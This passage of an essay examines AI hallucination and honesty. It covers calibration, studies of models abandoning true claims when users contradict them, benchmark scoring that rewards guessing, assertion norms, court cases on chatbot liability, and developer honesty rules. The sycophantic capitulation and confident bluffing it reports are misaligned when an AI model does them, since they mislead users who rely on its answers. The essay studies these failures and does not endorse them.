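Reynolds does not define knowledge, but requiring a live route to the facts for all knowledge would be too strict. Albert, the quiz contestant, had once learned that Queen Elizabeth died in 1603 but had no current access to the records. Since the date can't change, a dependable memory of it seems to be enough for knowledge. A model can plausibly know settled facts in the same way, but it can't know when tonight's train leaves without a timetable or a feed. Even with settled facts, anyone who thinks knowledge involves responding to evidence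 will want the model to drop an answer given good evidence against it and keep the answer when someone merely contradicts it.

### Confidence, and what happens when a user disagrees

A speaker can also adjust her confidence to the quality of her evidence. She is well calibrated if her stated confidence matches the share of her claims that turn out true. For example, three models might answer the same 20 questions and each get 15 right.

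| Stated confidence | Right answers | Calibration |
|---|---|---|
| 90% in ten answers, 60% in the other ten | 9 of the first ten, 6 of the others | Perfect |
| 75% in all twenty | 15 of 20 | Perfect |
| 95% in all twenty | 15 of 20 | 20 points overconfident |

The models in the first two rows are equally well calibrated, but only the first helps users tell its better answers from its worse ones.

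To sum up calibration in one number, researchers often group answers by stated confidence, square the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, average the squares and take the square root. If the model in the top row had got only seven of its first ten answers right, its gaps would have been 20 points and 0, giving an error of √((20² + 0²) / 2), or about 14 points.

Lee and Chowdhary (2025), in *AssertBench*, studied how contradiction affects models. They put 2,000 true claims from a fact-checking dataset to seven models, presenting each claim in three separate conversations. In one, the user claimed to know that the claim was correct; in another, the user claimed to know that it was incorrect; and in the third, the user said they did not know. The model gave its verdict and its confidence. They counted a model as holding its position if it judged the claim the same way whichever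 side the user took, even if its judgement was wrong.

Most of the models tended to side with the user. OpenAI's o3-mini was over 35 per cent more accurate when the user endorsed the claim than when the user had no view, and nearly 30 per cent less accurate when the user rejected it. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku became more accurate in both cases. Models were generally more likely to keep a position they had been confident about. When the user had no view, o3-mini's average confidence was about 89 per cent in the claims it later kept and 71 per cent in those it gave up. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet the figures were 81 and 78 per cent, while GPT-4o mini was more confident in the claims it gave up.

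Most of the models held their position more often on claims they had misjudged than on claims they had judged correctly. Lee and Chowdhary compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know less express greater certainty. But every claim in the test was true, so the models could misjudge a claim only by rejecting it. A model might reject a claim because it has learned something that conflicts with it, and accept a claim just because nothing seems wrong. Its rejections would then be harder to change than its acceptances, whether or not they were correct. A test that included false claims could distinguish between these explanations.

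The models' calibration error was highest when the user rejected a true claim. For o3-mini it was about 68 points higher than when the user endorsed the claim, and for Haiku about 15. Much of that difference arises because the models agreed with the user. A model that agreed with every user at 90 per cent confidence would always be right about the true claims that users endorsed and always wrong about those they rejected, so its error would rise from 10 points to 90 with no change in its stated confidence. The instructions also banned ambiguous answers, so none of the seven models, all several generations old, could answer "I don't know".

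### How often leading models guess

AA-Omniscience, a test from the firm Artificial Analysis, lets models decline to answer. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the first version, which had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. An automated system wrote the questions from authoritative sources and kept those that were hard enough. The models answer from memory, without search or other tools, and are told that declining is better than a wrong answer.

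Another model then grades the replies. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place. "24.8" is correct, "25" is partly correct and "28.0" is incorrect. A reply that the model isn't certain without checking a table counts as not attempted. The hallucination rate is the number of incorrect answers divided by the number of all replies that were not fully correct:

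hallucination rate = incorrect / (incorrect + partly correct + not attempted)

In October 2026 Artificial Analysis moved to a revised set of 3,000 questions. Its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gives rates of 4 per cent for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11 per cent for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 50 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. In November, its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) put OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at 59 per cent. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 is the most accurate model, with 79 per cent of the questions answered correctly, according to the firm's *AA-Omniscience v1.1* leaderboard.

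Some of the other figures can be calculated from the firm's net score, the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of incorrect ones. If N is the net score, H the hallucination rate and A the accuracy, all as fractions, then the incorrect share is H(1 − A), so N = A − H(1 − A) and A = (N + H) / (1 + H). Opus 5.5 has a net score of 48 and a hallucination rate of 50 per cent, so its accuracy is (0.48 + 0.50) / 1.50, or about 65 per cent. Fable 5.2 has a net score of 67 and an accuracy of 79 per cent, so it answers 12 per cent of the questions incorrectly, and its hallucination rate is 12/21, or about 57 per cent. Astra's accuracy is between 65 and 79 per cent, because it is second only to Fable's.

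| Model | Hallucination rate | Accuracy | Wrong answers per 100 questions | Wrong share of right and wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4% | 48% | 2 | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 11% | 58% | 5 | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 50% | about 65% | 17 | 21% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | about 57% | 79% | 12 | 13% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 59% | 65–79% | 12–21 | 14–24% |

Each model was tested at its highest effort setting. The setting can affect the rate, since Gemini 4 Carbon's is only 4 per cent at medium effort.

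The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model either gets wrong or declines, not the chance that an answer is wrong. Fable has a higher rate than Opus but gives fewer wrong answers, because it gets more questions right. Artificial Analysis describes the rate as measuring how often a model answers incorrectly "when it should have refused", but a wrong answer doesn't always mean that the model should have declined. A model might be sure of 70 answers out of 100, all of them right, and 70 per cent confident in the other 30. If it answers everything, it can expect 91 right answers and 9 wrong ones. Its net score, right answers minus wrong ones, is then 82, but its hallucination rate is 100 per cent because it declined none of the questions. If it declines the 30, its hallucination rate falls to zero and its net score falls to 70.

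The rate also doesn't separate models that bluff from models that have been misled. A wrong answer counts the same whether the model gave a widely repeated mistake a probability of 95 per cent or picked a date from dozens of equally likely ones. Accuracy has the opposite flaw, because it includes lucky guesses. These are probably rare, since the questions ask for exact names, dates and numbers, but a model that has narrowed the answer down to two candidates will often guess correctly.

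The rate also depends on the questions. On the old set, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reported 15 per cent for Argon and 51 per cent for the earlier GPT-6 Astra. On the revised set, Argon's rate dropped to 4 per cent, while GPT-6 Astra's hardly changed. Models must also answer these expert questions from memory, so the rates don't measure how often a chatbot with web search will be wrong about everyday matters such as trains.

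Argon's results count against a claim in *Epistemological Fault Lines*. Quattrociocchi and colleagues compare each stage of human judgement with a stage in a language model, and at the stage where people monitor their own errors, they find only "forced confidence and hallucination" in the model. Argon got 48 questions in 100 right and about 2 wrong, and it declined or gave a partial answer on the other 50. It could not have done that unless something in its workings distinguished the questions it could answer from those it couldn't.

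### Why it pays to guess

Adam Kalai and colleagues proposed in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that this guessing starts when models are trained on text. Some facts, such as an obscure person's birthday, follow no pattern, so a model that has rarely or never seen the date can't infer it from other text. It will still produce a date, because it was trained to produce likely text. Later training could teach it to say "I don't know", but developers want their models to do well on well-known tests. Most of these tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for anything else, so a model can only gain by guessing.

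Let p be the model's chance of being right if it answers. Its expected score for answering is p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0, which is p, and its score for declining is 0. Guessing therefore never scores worse than declining on average, and it scores better whenever p is above 0. With a six per cent chance that 23:40 is right, the model on the traveller's phone can expect 0.06 points for guessing and 0 for admitting that it has no timetable.

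When a test gives no credit for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", guessing can change how models rank. Suppose two models can each reliably answer 50 of 100 questions. One declines the rest and scores 50. The other guesses at the rest and is right one time in ten, so on average it scores 55 and states 45 falsehoods. A developer who chooses the higher score therefore chooses the model that bluffs. Training also favors bluffing if it rewards right answers and treats "I don't know" the same as a wrong answer. Jackson and colleagues accept this explanation and designed their test in response to it.

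### Charging for wrong answers

The proposed remedy is to choose a confidence threshold t, tell the model what it is, and take off t / (1 − t) points for a wrong answer. A right answer still earns one point and declining earns none. The expected score for answering is then

p − (1 − p) × t / (1 − t)

The expected score from answering is above zero when p(1 − t) > (1 − p)t. Multiplying out gives p − pt > t − pt, so p > t. To get the highest score, a model should therefore answer when its confidence p is above the threshold t and decline when it is below. For t = 0.75, a wrong answer loses 0.75 / 0.25 = 3 points.

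| Chance of being right | Expected score for answering | Better choice |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.90 − 0.10 × 3 = 0.60 | Answer |
| 0.75 | 0.75 − 0.25 × 3 = 0 | Either |
| 0.60 | 0.60 − 0.40 × 3 = −0.60 | Decline |
| 0.06 | 0.06 − 0.94 × 3 = −2.76 | Decline |

The net score on AA-Omniscience subtracts one point for each wrong answer, which corresponds to t = 0.5. It therefore rewards answering whenever the answer is more likely right than wrong, which helps explain how Fable can lead despite a hallucination rate of about 57 per cent. A heavier penalty would change the ranking. The last column below recalculates the scores with a penalty of three points.

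| Model | No penalty | One point (t = 0.5) | Three points (t = 0.75) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79 | 67 | 43 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65 | 48 | 13 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58 | 54 | 44 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48 | 46 | 42 |

Rounding in the published figures could shift the last column by three or four points, so Fable, Carbon and Argon are effectively tied. The comparison is also a little unfair to Fable and Opus, because their instructions did not say that a wrong answer would lose three points. They might have declined more often if the instructions had said so, which is a good reason to state the threshold there.

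The right threshold depends partly on whom the test is for. Bob, who valued a dry hike at 1 and being caught in the rain at −100, would need a penalty of 100 points, or a threshold of about 99 per cent. For his short walk without an umbrella, where he valued a soaking at only −5, a threshold of about 83 per cent would be enough. Using the same penalty for every question can't suit both outings, but a model that had learned to adjust to a stated threshold could serve either.

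A model can judge when to answer only if its confidence matches its accuracy. If it is 90 per cent confident in answers that are right 60 per cent of the time, it will answer when t is 0.75, expecting to gain 0.60 points per question, and lose 0.60 instead. The scoring gives developers a reason to fix this, but not a method. A model can also avoid the penalty by declining every question. On the first version of AA-Omniscience, that would have earned a score of 0 and fourth place among the 36 models tested, as Jackson and colleagues acknowledge. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025) reported at the launch that all but three models were more likely to hallucinate than to answer correctly. The best model now scores 67, so a score of 0 would no longer look impressive.

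### What has changed since

Kalai and colleagues argued that adding more hallucination tests would achieve little while the best-known tests kept rewarding guesses, and that those tests should change their scoring. One widely followed ranking has partly done this. In the index that Artificial Analysis (2026) launched in October, AA-Omniscience makes up 15 per cent of a model's overall score, with 10 percentage points for accuracy and 5 for a low hallucination rate.

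That split doesn't favour every guess. Per 1,000 questions, Gemini 4 Carbon gets 580 right and about 46 wrong, which gives it 5.80 points for accuracy and 4.45 for its low hallucination rate, a total of 10.25. If it also answered 100 of the questions it had declined and got half of them right, it would have 630 right and 96 wrong. Its hallucination rate would rise to 96 / 370, or 26 per cent, and its total would fall to about 10.00. Other parts of the index still don't penalise wrong guesses. HLE-Diamond, a test of expert knowledge and reasoning that makes up another 10 per cent, is scored only on whether the answer matches the correct one.

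Hallucination rates have fallen since the test began. In November 2025 OpenAI's GPT-5 answered 39 per cent of the questions correctly and had a hallucination rate of 81 per cent. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that the rate fell from 92 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 51 per cent for GPT-6 Astra, while accuracy rose modestly. So a developer can cut guessing substantially without making a model less knowledgeable. But released models differ in many ways, so comparing them doesn't show whether new scoring caused the improvement. Scoring on public tests can't be the only thing that determines how much a model guesses, because the large developers all compete on much the same tests and their models' rates range from 4 to 59 per cent.

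A developer could use the same formula as a reward in training, giving one point for a right answer, none for "I don't know" and minus three for a wrong answer. This works only for questions whose answers the developer can check, so the model would have to generalize from those to the rest.

It would also withhold some right answers. Of the two Gemini models, for example, Carbon gives ten more right answers per 100 questions than Argon, and between two and three more wrong ones. Some of those ten may come from greater knowledge rather than a greater tendency to answer. Taking the figures as they stand, Carbon scores higher for any threshold below about 80 per cent, and Argon scores higher above that.

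## Which rule is broken, and who answers for it

Suppose the model on the traveller's phone asserts that the last train leaves at 23:40. Whether it breaks a rule depends on how it got the time and when the train really leaves. In the first two cases below, it has no timetable and guesses, giving 23:40 a probability of six per cent. In the other two, it takes the time from the rail company's live feed, which is normally reliable but has a misprint in the last case.

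| Rule | Guess, true | Guess, false | Feed, true | Feed, false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth norm | Keeps it by luck | Breaks it | Keeps it | Breaks it |
| Belief norm | Breaks it | Breaks it | Keeps it, if models have beliefs | Keeps it, if models have beliefs |
| Justification norm | Breaks it | Breaks it | Keeps it | Keeps it |
| Knowledge norm | Breaks it | Breaks it | Keeps it, if models have beliefs | Breaks it, with an excuse |

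The guess breaks the belief norm because the model has no belief about the time. Anyone who thinks that models have no beliefs must also say that a model breaks this norm even when it copies the right time from the feed, which is hard to accept. Lackey's rule is easier to apply, because researchers could test whether the model's grounds affect its answer by changing the time in the feed and seeing whether the answer changes.

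Which rule is right therefore hardly matters for a bluff. Williamson and his critics disagree about the misprint, but even there they agree that nobody should blame the speaker.

Williamson excuses speakers who reasonably take themselves to know, but a model without a timetable has no such excuse, since nothing in the text it was given supports the answer 23:40. It is like a clerk whose employer pays him for each right answer but not for saying "I don't know". The pay explains why he bluffs, and his employer is partly to blame for setting it up that way. A model's developer deserves a larger share of the blame than the employer, because the clerk could have turned down the job, whereas the model had no say in its training.

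### If the model asserts nothing

On Butlin and Viebahn's view, the model asserts nothing and so breaks no norm of assertion, but the traveller may still miss her train. Similarly, a vandal who turns a signpost round may not have asserted anything, but walkers who get lost because of it can still complain about him.

The traveller asked a question and got an answer in the form people use to vouch for things. She may reasonably suppose that somebody vouches for it and that it has some connection with the timetable. She is wrong only about the first if the model took the time from the feed, and wrong about both if it guessed.

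Sparrow et al. argue that a machine's outputs are worthless as evidence unless a human being vouches for the machine. They use Brandom's example of a parrot that reliably squawks "That is red!" at red things. A hearer can infer that something red is nearby, as she could from a light sensor, but the parrot has not told her so. Yet they also accept that someone can watch a machine over time and conclude that it tracks something, and that she is then responsible for that conclusion. So an output that nobody vouches for can be good evidence for a person who has a record of the machine's reliability, but the traveller has only the sentence to go on.

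For her, getting a guess is worse than having nobody vouch for the answer. A reliable feed would get her home even if nobody answered for it, while a company that answered for a guess could only compensate her afterwards. A general notice that the model can make mistakes would correct her impression that someone vouches for the answer. But if the same notice appears under every answer, it doesn't help her tell a six per cent guess from a reliable answer, such as the name of a capital city.

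### What the answers are for

A thing can fail to work as it should without having asserted or promised anything, as a heart does when it beats too slowly. Simion and Kelp (2023), in *Trustworthy artificial intelligence*, derive obligations for AI systems from standards of this kind. An artefact has a design function, which comes from its designer's intentions, and may also have an etiological function, which comes from its history. Knives have the etiological function of cutting because earlier knives cut, people benefited, and this helps explain why there are still knives.

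When the two functions conflict, Simion and Kelp give priority to the etiological one. Cancer-detecting programs exist partly because they find the simplest tumours, so a program whose design leaves it unable to recognise them is malfunctioning, even if it works exactly as its designers planned.

Simion and Kelp say the same about telling people things. The practice has survived because it gave hearers knowledge, so it malfunctions when speakers tell people things the speakers themselves do not know. If chatbots also remain in use because their answers inform people, a similar standard applies to them, whether or not they believe or assert anything.

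Under the functional standard, a system must work in a way that reliably fulfils its function in normal conditions. A guess of 23:40 is therefore a malfunction even if it is right, just as a stopped clock is still broken when it shows the right time. An answer taken from a misprinted feed need not be a malfunction, just as a healthy heart can fail to keep a badly bleeding patient alive. The justification norm leads to the same verdicts in these cases.

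Nejati-Mehr and colleagues doubt that a tool can have obligations or commitments. People say that a kettle ought to boil water, but nobody thinks it owes them this. Their objection allows that a model can malfunction, but it means that the traveller's complaint cannot be against the model, just as a complaint about a faulty kettle cannot be against the kettle. Someone who made, sold or installed it has to answer for the fault.

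A system's function may also work against the person using it. If shops kept using an assistant like the one in Liang and colleagues' simulated marketplace because its false claims sold goods, that history would give it the function of making such claims. By the functional standard, it would be working properly when it misled a shopper.

### Speaking for someone else

If the model cannot be responsible for what it outputs, perhaps it speaks on behalf of someone who can. Williams and Bayne trace this idea to Philip Nickel, who in 2013 compared machines to an eight-year-old girl whose father sends her to the shop for a bag of flour. She speaks to the shopkeeper, but the request is her father's and he is responsible for it. Nickel thought that responsibility for artificial speech lies with people or companies, or with nobody.

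The comparison is harder to apply when the child makes a mistake. If she asks for sugar by mistake, her father has not asked for sugar, though he may have to pay for it. A chatbot's false answer is often a similar mistake that its owner never intended, so the owner may be responsible for the answer without having asserted it.

Green and Michel describe a clearer case, in which a police department uses an AI system to issue traffic fines and implicitly endorses every fine it issues. The fines are the department's, even though no officer wrote them, and a driver knows whom to challenge. Arora's version is broader and also counts talking clocks and thermometers as making proxy assertions.

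Williams and Bayne reply that a general-purpose chatbot usually has no clear principal. A person chose the words of a recorded warning to mind the gap, or of a brother's text that a phone reads out, but nobody chose the words of the chatbot's answer about the train. The developer has not adopted a policy of endorsing whatever the chatbot outputs either.

Their second reply, taken from Butlin and Viebahn, applies even where there is a principal. Someone who reads out another person's script asserts nothing herself. If chatbots are like that, the proxy account leaves out everything that makes them more than talking clocks. A representative who is free to choose her own words makes her own assertions about what her principal thinks. A chatbot of that kind would need the understanding and accountability that the account was supposed to make unnecessary.

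The rail company with three managers suggests an answer to the second reply. Suppose a program counts the managers' votes and posts "The last train will run tonight". The announcement is still the company's, even if the program understands nothing, because the company set up the procedure and stands behind the result. So a device can do more than repeat a script and still only convey its owner's assertion, provided the owner has accepted the results in advance. This would cover the police system and perhaps a chatbot that a company uses to answer its customers, but not a general-purpose chatbot whose developer hasn't accepted its output in advance.

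*Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* argues that there can be a gap in responsibility for what a chatbot says even when a company clearly owns it. The paper imagines "Alexa 2.0", a household assistant that continues to learn from its owner. He asks it to turn the oven on at six and comes home to cold food. Amazon's technicians find no defect and tell him that the device is still learning. The paper says Amazon would be responsible for a defective product, but not for each false statement that the sun is shining. So nobody seems to owe the owner what a human speaker would have owed him personally. The paper concludes that we should extend the notion of responsibility to some chatbots, because otherwise we would have no language to describe what they do.

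That last step doesn't follow, since we can say that a device produced a false sentence without saying that it asserted one. A company may also owe a particular customer accurate information. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal decided that an airline did.

### What courts have decided

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022. The same day, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. It answered that people who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The answer linked to a page that gave the opposite rule, and Air Canada refused to pay. In the small-claims decision *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal awarded Moffatt $650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

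Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, took this to imply that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". The chatbot was part of the airline's website, and he thought it made no difference whether information came from a chatbot or a static page. Air Canada also had not explained why customers should check one part of its website against another.

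Moffatt had to show that Air Canada owed him a duty of care, that its information was untrue or misleading, that it had been negligent, and that his reasonable reliance on the information had caused a loss. He would have had no claim if the answer had been careless but true, or if it had been false even though the airline had taken reasonable care to prevent that. Rivers didn't have to decide whether the chatbot believed or asserted anything. He found that the airline owed the duty because Moffatt was its customer, so a company can owe a particular hearer accurate information even when a machine composes the answer.

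OpenAI won a different kind of case in Georgia in May 2025. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats Defamation Lawsuit Over ChatGPT Hallucination* (2025) describes it as apparently the first suit to allege that a chatbot had produced defamatory content. A journalist named Riehl had asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit, and the summary wrongly stated that Mark Walters, a radio host, was accused of embezzling money. *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, on Eric Goldman's blog, quotes the court's reasons.

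- Riehl had seen OpenAI's warnings and knew that ChatGPT sometimes made things up. A reasonable reader in his position would not have taken the output as fact without checking it.
- Walters had not shown what precautions a reasonable publisher would have taken. A publisher isn't negligent just because it knows it can make mistakes.
- Walters conceded that he had suffered no actual damages.

The court also found that OpenAI had not acted with "actual malice", which in American defamation law means publishing a statement while knowing it is false or recklessly disregarding whether it is. Liars know that what they say is false, while reckless disregard is close to Frankfurt's bullshit. The court looked for malice in OpenAI, not in ChatGPT, and found that the company had gone to great lengths to reduce errors. A developer can evidently care about the truth while its model outputs a sentence that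 no evidence supports.

Goldman, a law professor, points out that if general warnings were enough to prevent liability, no suit of this kind could succeed. He also thinks OpenAI is large enough to set the industry standard by which a court would judge its care. But the ruling may apply only to readers who know not to trust the output. Riehl had good reason to doubt it and knew within 90 minutes that it was false, whereas Moffatt had no reason to doubt the airline's website.

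A German court has since been much stricter. Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, reports that on 28 May 2026 a regional court in Munich held Google directly liable for its AI Overviews, the summaries it generates for search queries. One overview had wrongly said that a publishing house ran subscription scams under changing names. According to the headnotes of the judgment, LG München I (2026), such overviews are the search company's own content, not search results. Google therefore could not use the liability protection European law gives to search engines and to hosts of other people's material.

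The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026) adds that the court rejected the argument that users can check the sources themselves, reasoning that Google could have checked too. PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* reports that the publishers had alerted Google by lawyer's letter, by email and through its online form, but that Google still had not compared the overview with its sources. The judgment granted only an interim injunction, and Google said it would appeal, according to Xpert.Digital's *When AI commits character assassination* (2026).

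A court can apply a stricter rule when it orders a speaker to stop repeating a falsehood than when it awards damages. Under German law, the claimant doesn't have to prove fault to get such an order, so the law comes close to enforcing the truth norm. This is less harsh than it sounds, because a speaker who learns that a claim is false should stop making it under any of the rules.

A Delaware judge has let the activist Robby Starbuck continue a suit against Google over its former chatbot, Bard. Starbuck says Bard falsely accused him of sexual assault, among other things. Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) reports that the ruling of 24 July relied on ordinary defamation precedents and left the new questions for later. Less than two weeks earlier, Delaware officials had proposed a legal form for companies that run autonomously.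 If it became law, a chatbot's operator could be a legal person with no human being in charge. A customer could then sue the operator, but there might be no human to blame.

Someone can be legally responsible for a statement without having asserted it, just as a dog's owner may have to pay for the dog's bite. Moffatt's case requires only that kind of responsibility. The Munich court went further, and closer to the proxy view, by treating the overviews as Google's own statements even though nobody at Google had chosen or approved the words.

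### People who repeat an output

If the traveller tells a friend that the last train leaves at 23:40, she has made an assertion, whether or not her phone made one. She believes it, so she isn't bluffing about the train. But her friend may assume that she checked a timetable, and her grounds are only as good as her reasons for relying on the model.

If someone repeats what a clerk told her and a friend asks "How do you know?", she can refer the friend to the clerk, who can then defend the claim. Sparrow et al. argue that "the machine said so" doesn't work this way. It may excuse her, but it can't justify the claim, because the machine can't take over responsibility for it. This seems right if she has only the sentence on her screen. She would have a better answer if she could say that the model uses the company's live feed and that its times have been right all month.

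Riehl received a false claim about Walters and checked it. If he had published it as fact, he would have asserted it himself, and OpenAI's warnings would have been a reason to blame him, since he had read them. Starbuck's suit alleges that Google deliberately built a bias against him into its model, which he says he learned from the chatbot. He named his source, as a speaker in his position should. The judge declined to dismiss the theory before seeing any evidence, because the system might be able to examine its own programming. But a chatbot's account of how its developer built it needs independent support, just as a train time it gives does.

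It can also be unfair to hold people responsible for the outputs they repeat. Suppose the rail company tells a clerk to read out times from a model and sign for each one, but gives him no timetable to check them against. Sparrow et al. warn against such arrangements, in which people must vouch for claims they cannot verify. The company created the risk and could have provided a timetable, so it should answer for the errors.

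### The rules that developers publish

Developers also write rules for their models. Anthropic's 2026 constitution for Claude calls honesty "a core aspect of our vision for Claude's ethical character", as Nejati-Mehr and colleagues note. Under it, Claude should basically never lie to or actively deceive the people it deals with, and should be calibrated and open about its confidence. These rules cover sincere assertions, not role-play or persuasive essays a user has requested.

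The ban on lying is close to the belief norm but weaker. It forbids Claude to state what it believes is false, whereas the belief norm also forbids it to state something it has no belief about. A model that guessed 23:40 without any view about the train would not have lied, but it would have broken the rule about confidence, because an unqualified answer conveys far more than six per cent confidence. That rule is closest to the justification norm, but it sets no minimum level of justification, so Claude could offer a guess if it made clear how weak the guess was. Neither rule requires knowledge, so a Claude model that repeated a misprint from a reliable feed would have broken neither.

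The first version of OpenAI's equivalent, the Model Spec, from May 2024, ranked five outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. The ranking depends on whether the answer is right, but a model has to apply it before it knows that, so in practice it works as a justification norm. We can see how by assigning the outcomes scores of 2, 1, 0, −1 and −4, and letting p be the chance of being right.

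- A confident answer has an expected score of 2p − 4(1 − p), or 6p − 4.
- A hedged answer has an expected score of p − (1 − p), or 2p − 1.
- Declining scores 0.

With these scores, the model should answer confidently when p is above 0.75, hedge when it is between 0.5 and 0.75, and decline when it is below 0.5. Different scores with the same ranking would give different thresholds, so the ranking alone does not determine how much evidence is enough. In 2025 the Model Spec also included a rule of thumb that a model should mention uncertainty whenever that uncertainty would, or should, affect what the user does. This is close to the maxim of Consideration, under which Norma should not flatly tell Bob, before his dangerous hike, that it won't rain.

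In October 2026 OpenAI reorganised the Model Spec around five values. Honesty and transparency is one of them, but the foundation is faithfulness to human intent. A traveller who asks for a train time normally wants to catch the train, so being faithful to her intent means not giving her a guess that looks like a fact. Of the standards discussed here, this one is closest to Nejati-Mehr and colleagues' view that an honest speaker cooperates with the purpose of the conversation.

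Faithfulness and honesty can conflict when two people's intentions differ. Nejati-Mehr and colleagues discuss an accountant who promises her boss that she will lie to the auditors, and does. She is faithful to her boss but dishonest with the auditors. Similarly, a taxi firm could instruct its chatbot to tell a traveller that the last train has gone when it hasn't. A chatbot faithful only to the firm would deceive her, so she needs it to be honest even when the firm tells it to lie.

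Published rules also affect what users are entitled to expect. A warning that a model makes mistakes gives the traveller reason to check its answers, while a rule that the model should convey its real confidence gives her some reason to rely on an answer stated without caveats. The Georgia court counted OpenAI's warnings in the company's favour. By the same reasoning, a court could count a developer's published rules against the developer if its model stated a guess as fact.

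## Trust in integrity and trust in competence

A developer can publish a sincere rule against bluffing and still release a model that bluffs. It can also release a model that never bluffs but misreads timetables. A traveller who relies on either model could miss her train, but the two need different fixes. The first lacks integrity because it misrepresents what it has grounds to assert, while the second lacks competence because it is bad at finding things out. A hearer deciding how far to trust a speaker has to consider both integrity and competence.

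### Relying on someone and trusting her

Immanuel Kant took his walks at such regular times that his neighbours could use him as a clock. Baier points out in *Trust and Antitrust* (1986) that if Kant had slept in one day, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have let them down. They relied on him, meaning that they acted on the assumption that he would appear at the usual time, but they did not trust him to appear.

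Baier thinks that to trust someone is to rely on that person's good will. She describes a shop where someone has deliberately poisoned food. Customers may have no choice but to keep shopping there, counting on the guards to frighten off poisoners and on the shopkeeper to protect his profits. "We can still rely where we no longer trust," she writes. The traveller could rely on a developer in the same way. If wrong train times drive users away, the developer has a commercial reason to prevent them, whether or not anyone there cares about her.

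Richard Holton looked instead at the attitude of the person who trusts. On his account, she relies on someone from a "participant stance", which means she treats him as a person and is ready to feel betrayed if he fails her and grateful if he doesn't. *Trust, Reliance and the Participant Stance* raises a puzzle for both accounts: people rely on things for practical reasons but don't trust for practical reasons. If the bystander is the only person on the platform, the traveller may have to plan her evening around his answer, which gives her a good reason to rely on him but no reason to trust him.

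On Katherine Hawley's account, to trust someone to do something is to believe that he has a commitment to do it and to rely on him to meet that commitment. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* illustrates this with someone who reliably brings too much lunch to work. A colleague may come to rely on the leftovers, but he doesn't betray her if there are none one day, because he had no commitment to feed her.

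Baier and Hawley seem to disagree about a clerk who dislikes passengers but takes pride in never giving a wrong time. The clerk has no good will towards the traveller, yet she can apparently trust his answer. Hawley can explain this because the clerk commits himself by answering. Her account also allows for cases where neither trust nor distrust is appropriate. Hawley (2015), in *(Un)trustworthiness and (In)competence*, imagines being cross with a colleague for not reminding her of a meeting. She would be at fault, because the colleague had no obligation to remind her. If nobody has undertaken to give the traveller correct train times through her phone, she can rely on the phone, but on Hawley's account trusting it would be a similar mistake.

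### Meaning well and knowing one's limits

When asked what makes someone trustworthy, people tend to think first of honesty and good will. Hawley adds knowledge, skill and self-control. A very nice person may still be untrustworthy because she can't refuse requests and so misses deadlines, or because she overrates her abilities. Likewise, some speakers are untrustworthy because they lie or bullshit, and others because they sincerely overestimate what they know. Hawley suspects that many people fail far more often through overcommitment or overconfidence than through deliberate dishonesty.

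*How to be trustworthy* (Hawley, 2019) defines trustworthiness as avoiding unfulfilled commitments. A person can do that by meeting the commitments she has and by not taking on ones she can't meet. Hawley thinks that asserting involves promising to speak truthfully, and that the speaker keeps or breaks this promise in making it. Someone who promises to be at the station by eight can still set off early or take a taxi, but someone who has said that the train leaves at 23:40 can do nothing more to make it true, so she has to take all her care before she speaks. She needs to know about trains and also how much she knows about them.

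This standard is hard on the misled clerk, who made such a promise and broke it through no fault of his own. Hawley recognises that circumstances can make it harder to be trustworthy, and that other people don't always see those circumstances. A clerk whose employer never sends him new timetables will look less trustworthy than an equally careful colleague at a better-run station.

A speaker could avoid breaking promises by never making any, but Hawley regards this as a vice too. People with this vice hedge everything and never volunteer information in case they get it wrong. People who want to help are probably more often tempted to take on too much. Baier describes a babysitter who decides the nursery would look better purple and starts painting it. However kind her motives, she is untrustworthy as a babysitter, because she has taken on more than the parents entrusted to her. A bystander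 who invents a train time because he can't bear to send a traveller away with nothing makes a similar mistake.

### Which qualities to look for

The philosopher Onora O'Neill thinks people talk too much about trust and too little about who deserves it. In a 2013 talk, *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*, she says a hearer should ask whether someone is competent, honest and reliable in the matter at hand. She would trust a certain teacher to teach a class to read, but not to drive the school minibus. She has friends who are competent and honest but would forget to post a letter, and others who are confident but overestimate their competence.

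Researchers who study trust in organisations often list ability, benevolence and integrity instead. Ability corresponds to O'Neill's competence, and it too varies from one task to another. Integrity means holding to principles that the truster accepts, so it includes honesty and much of what O'Neill calls reliability. The main difference is benevolence, which means wanting to do the truster good for reasons other than profit.

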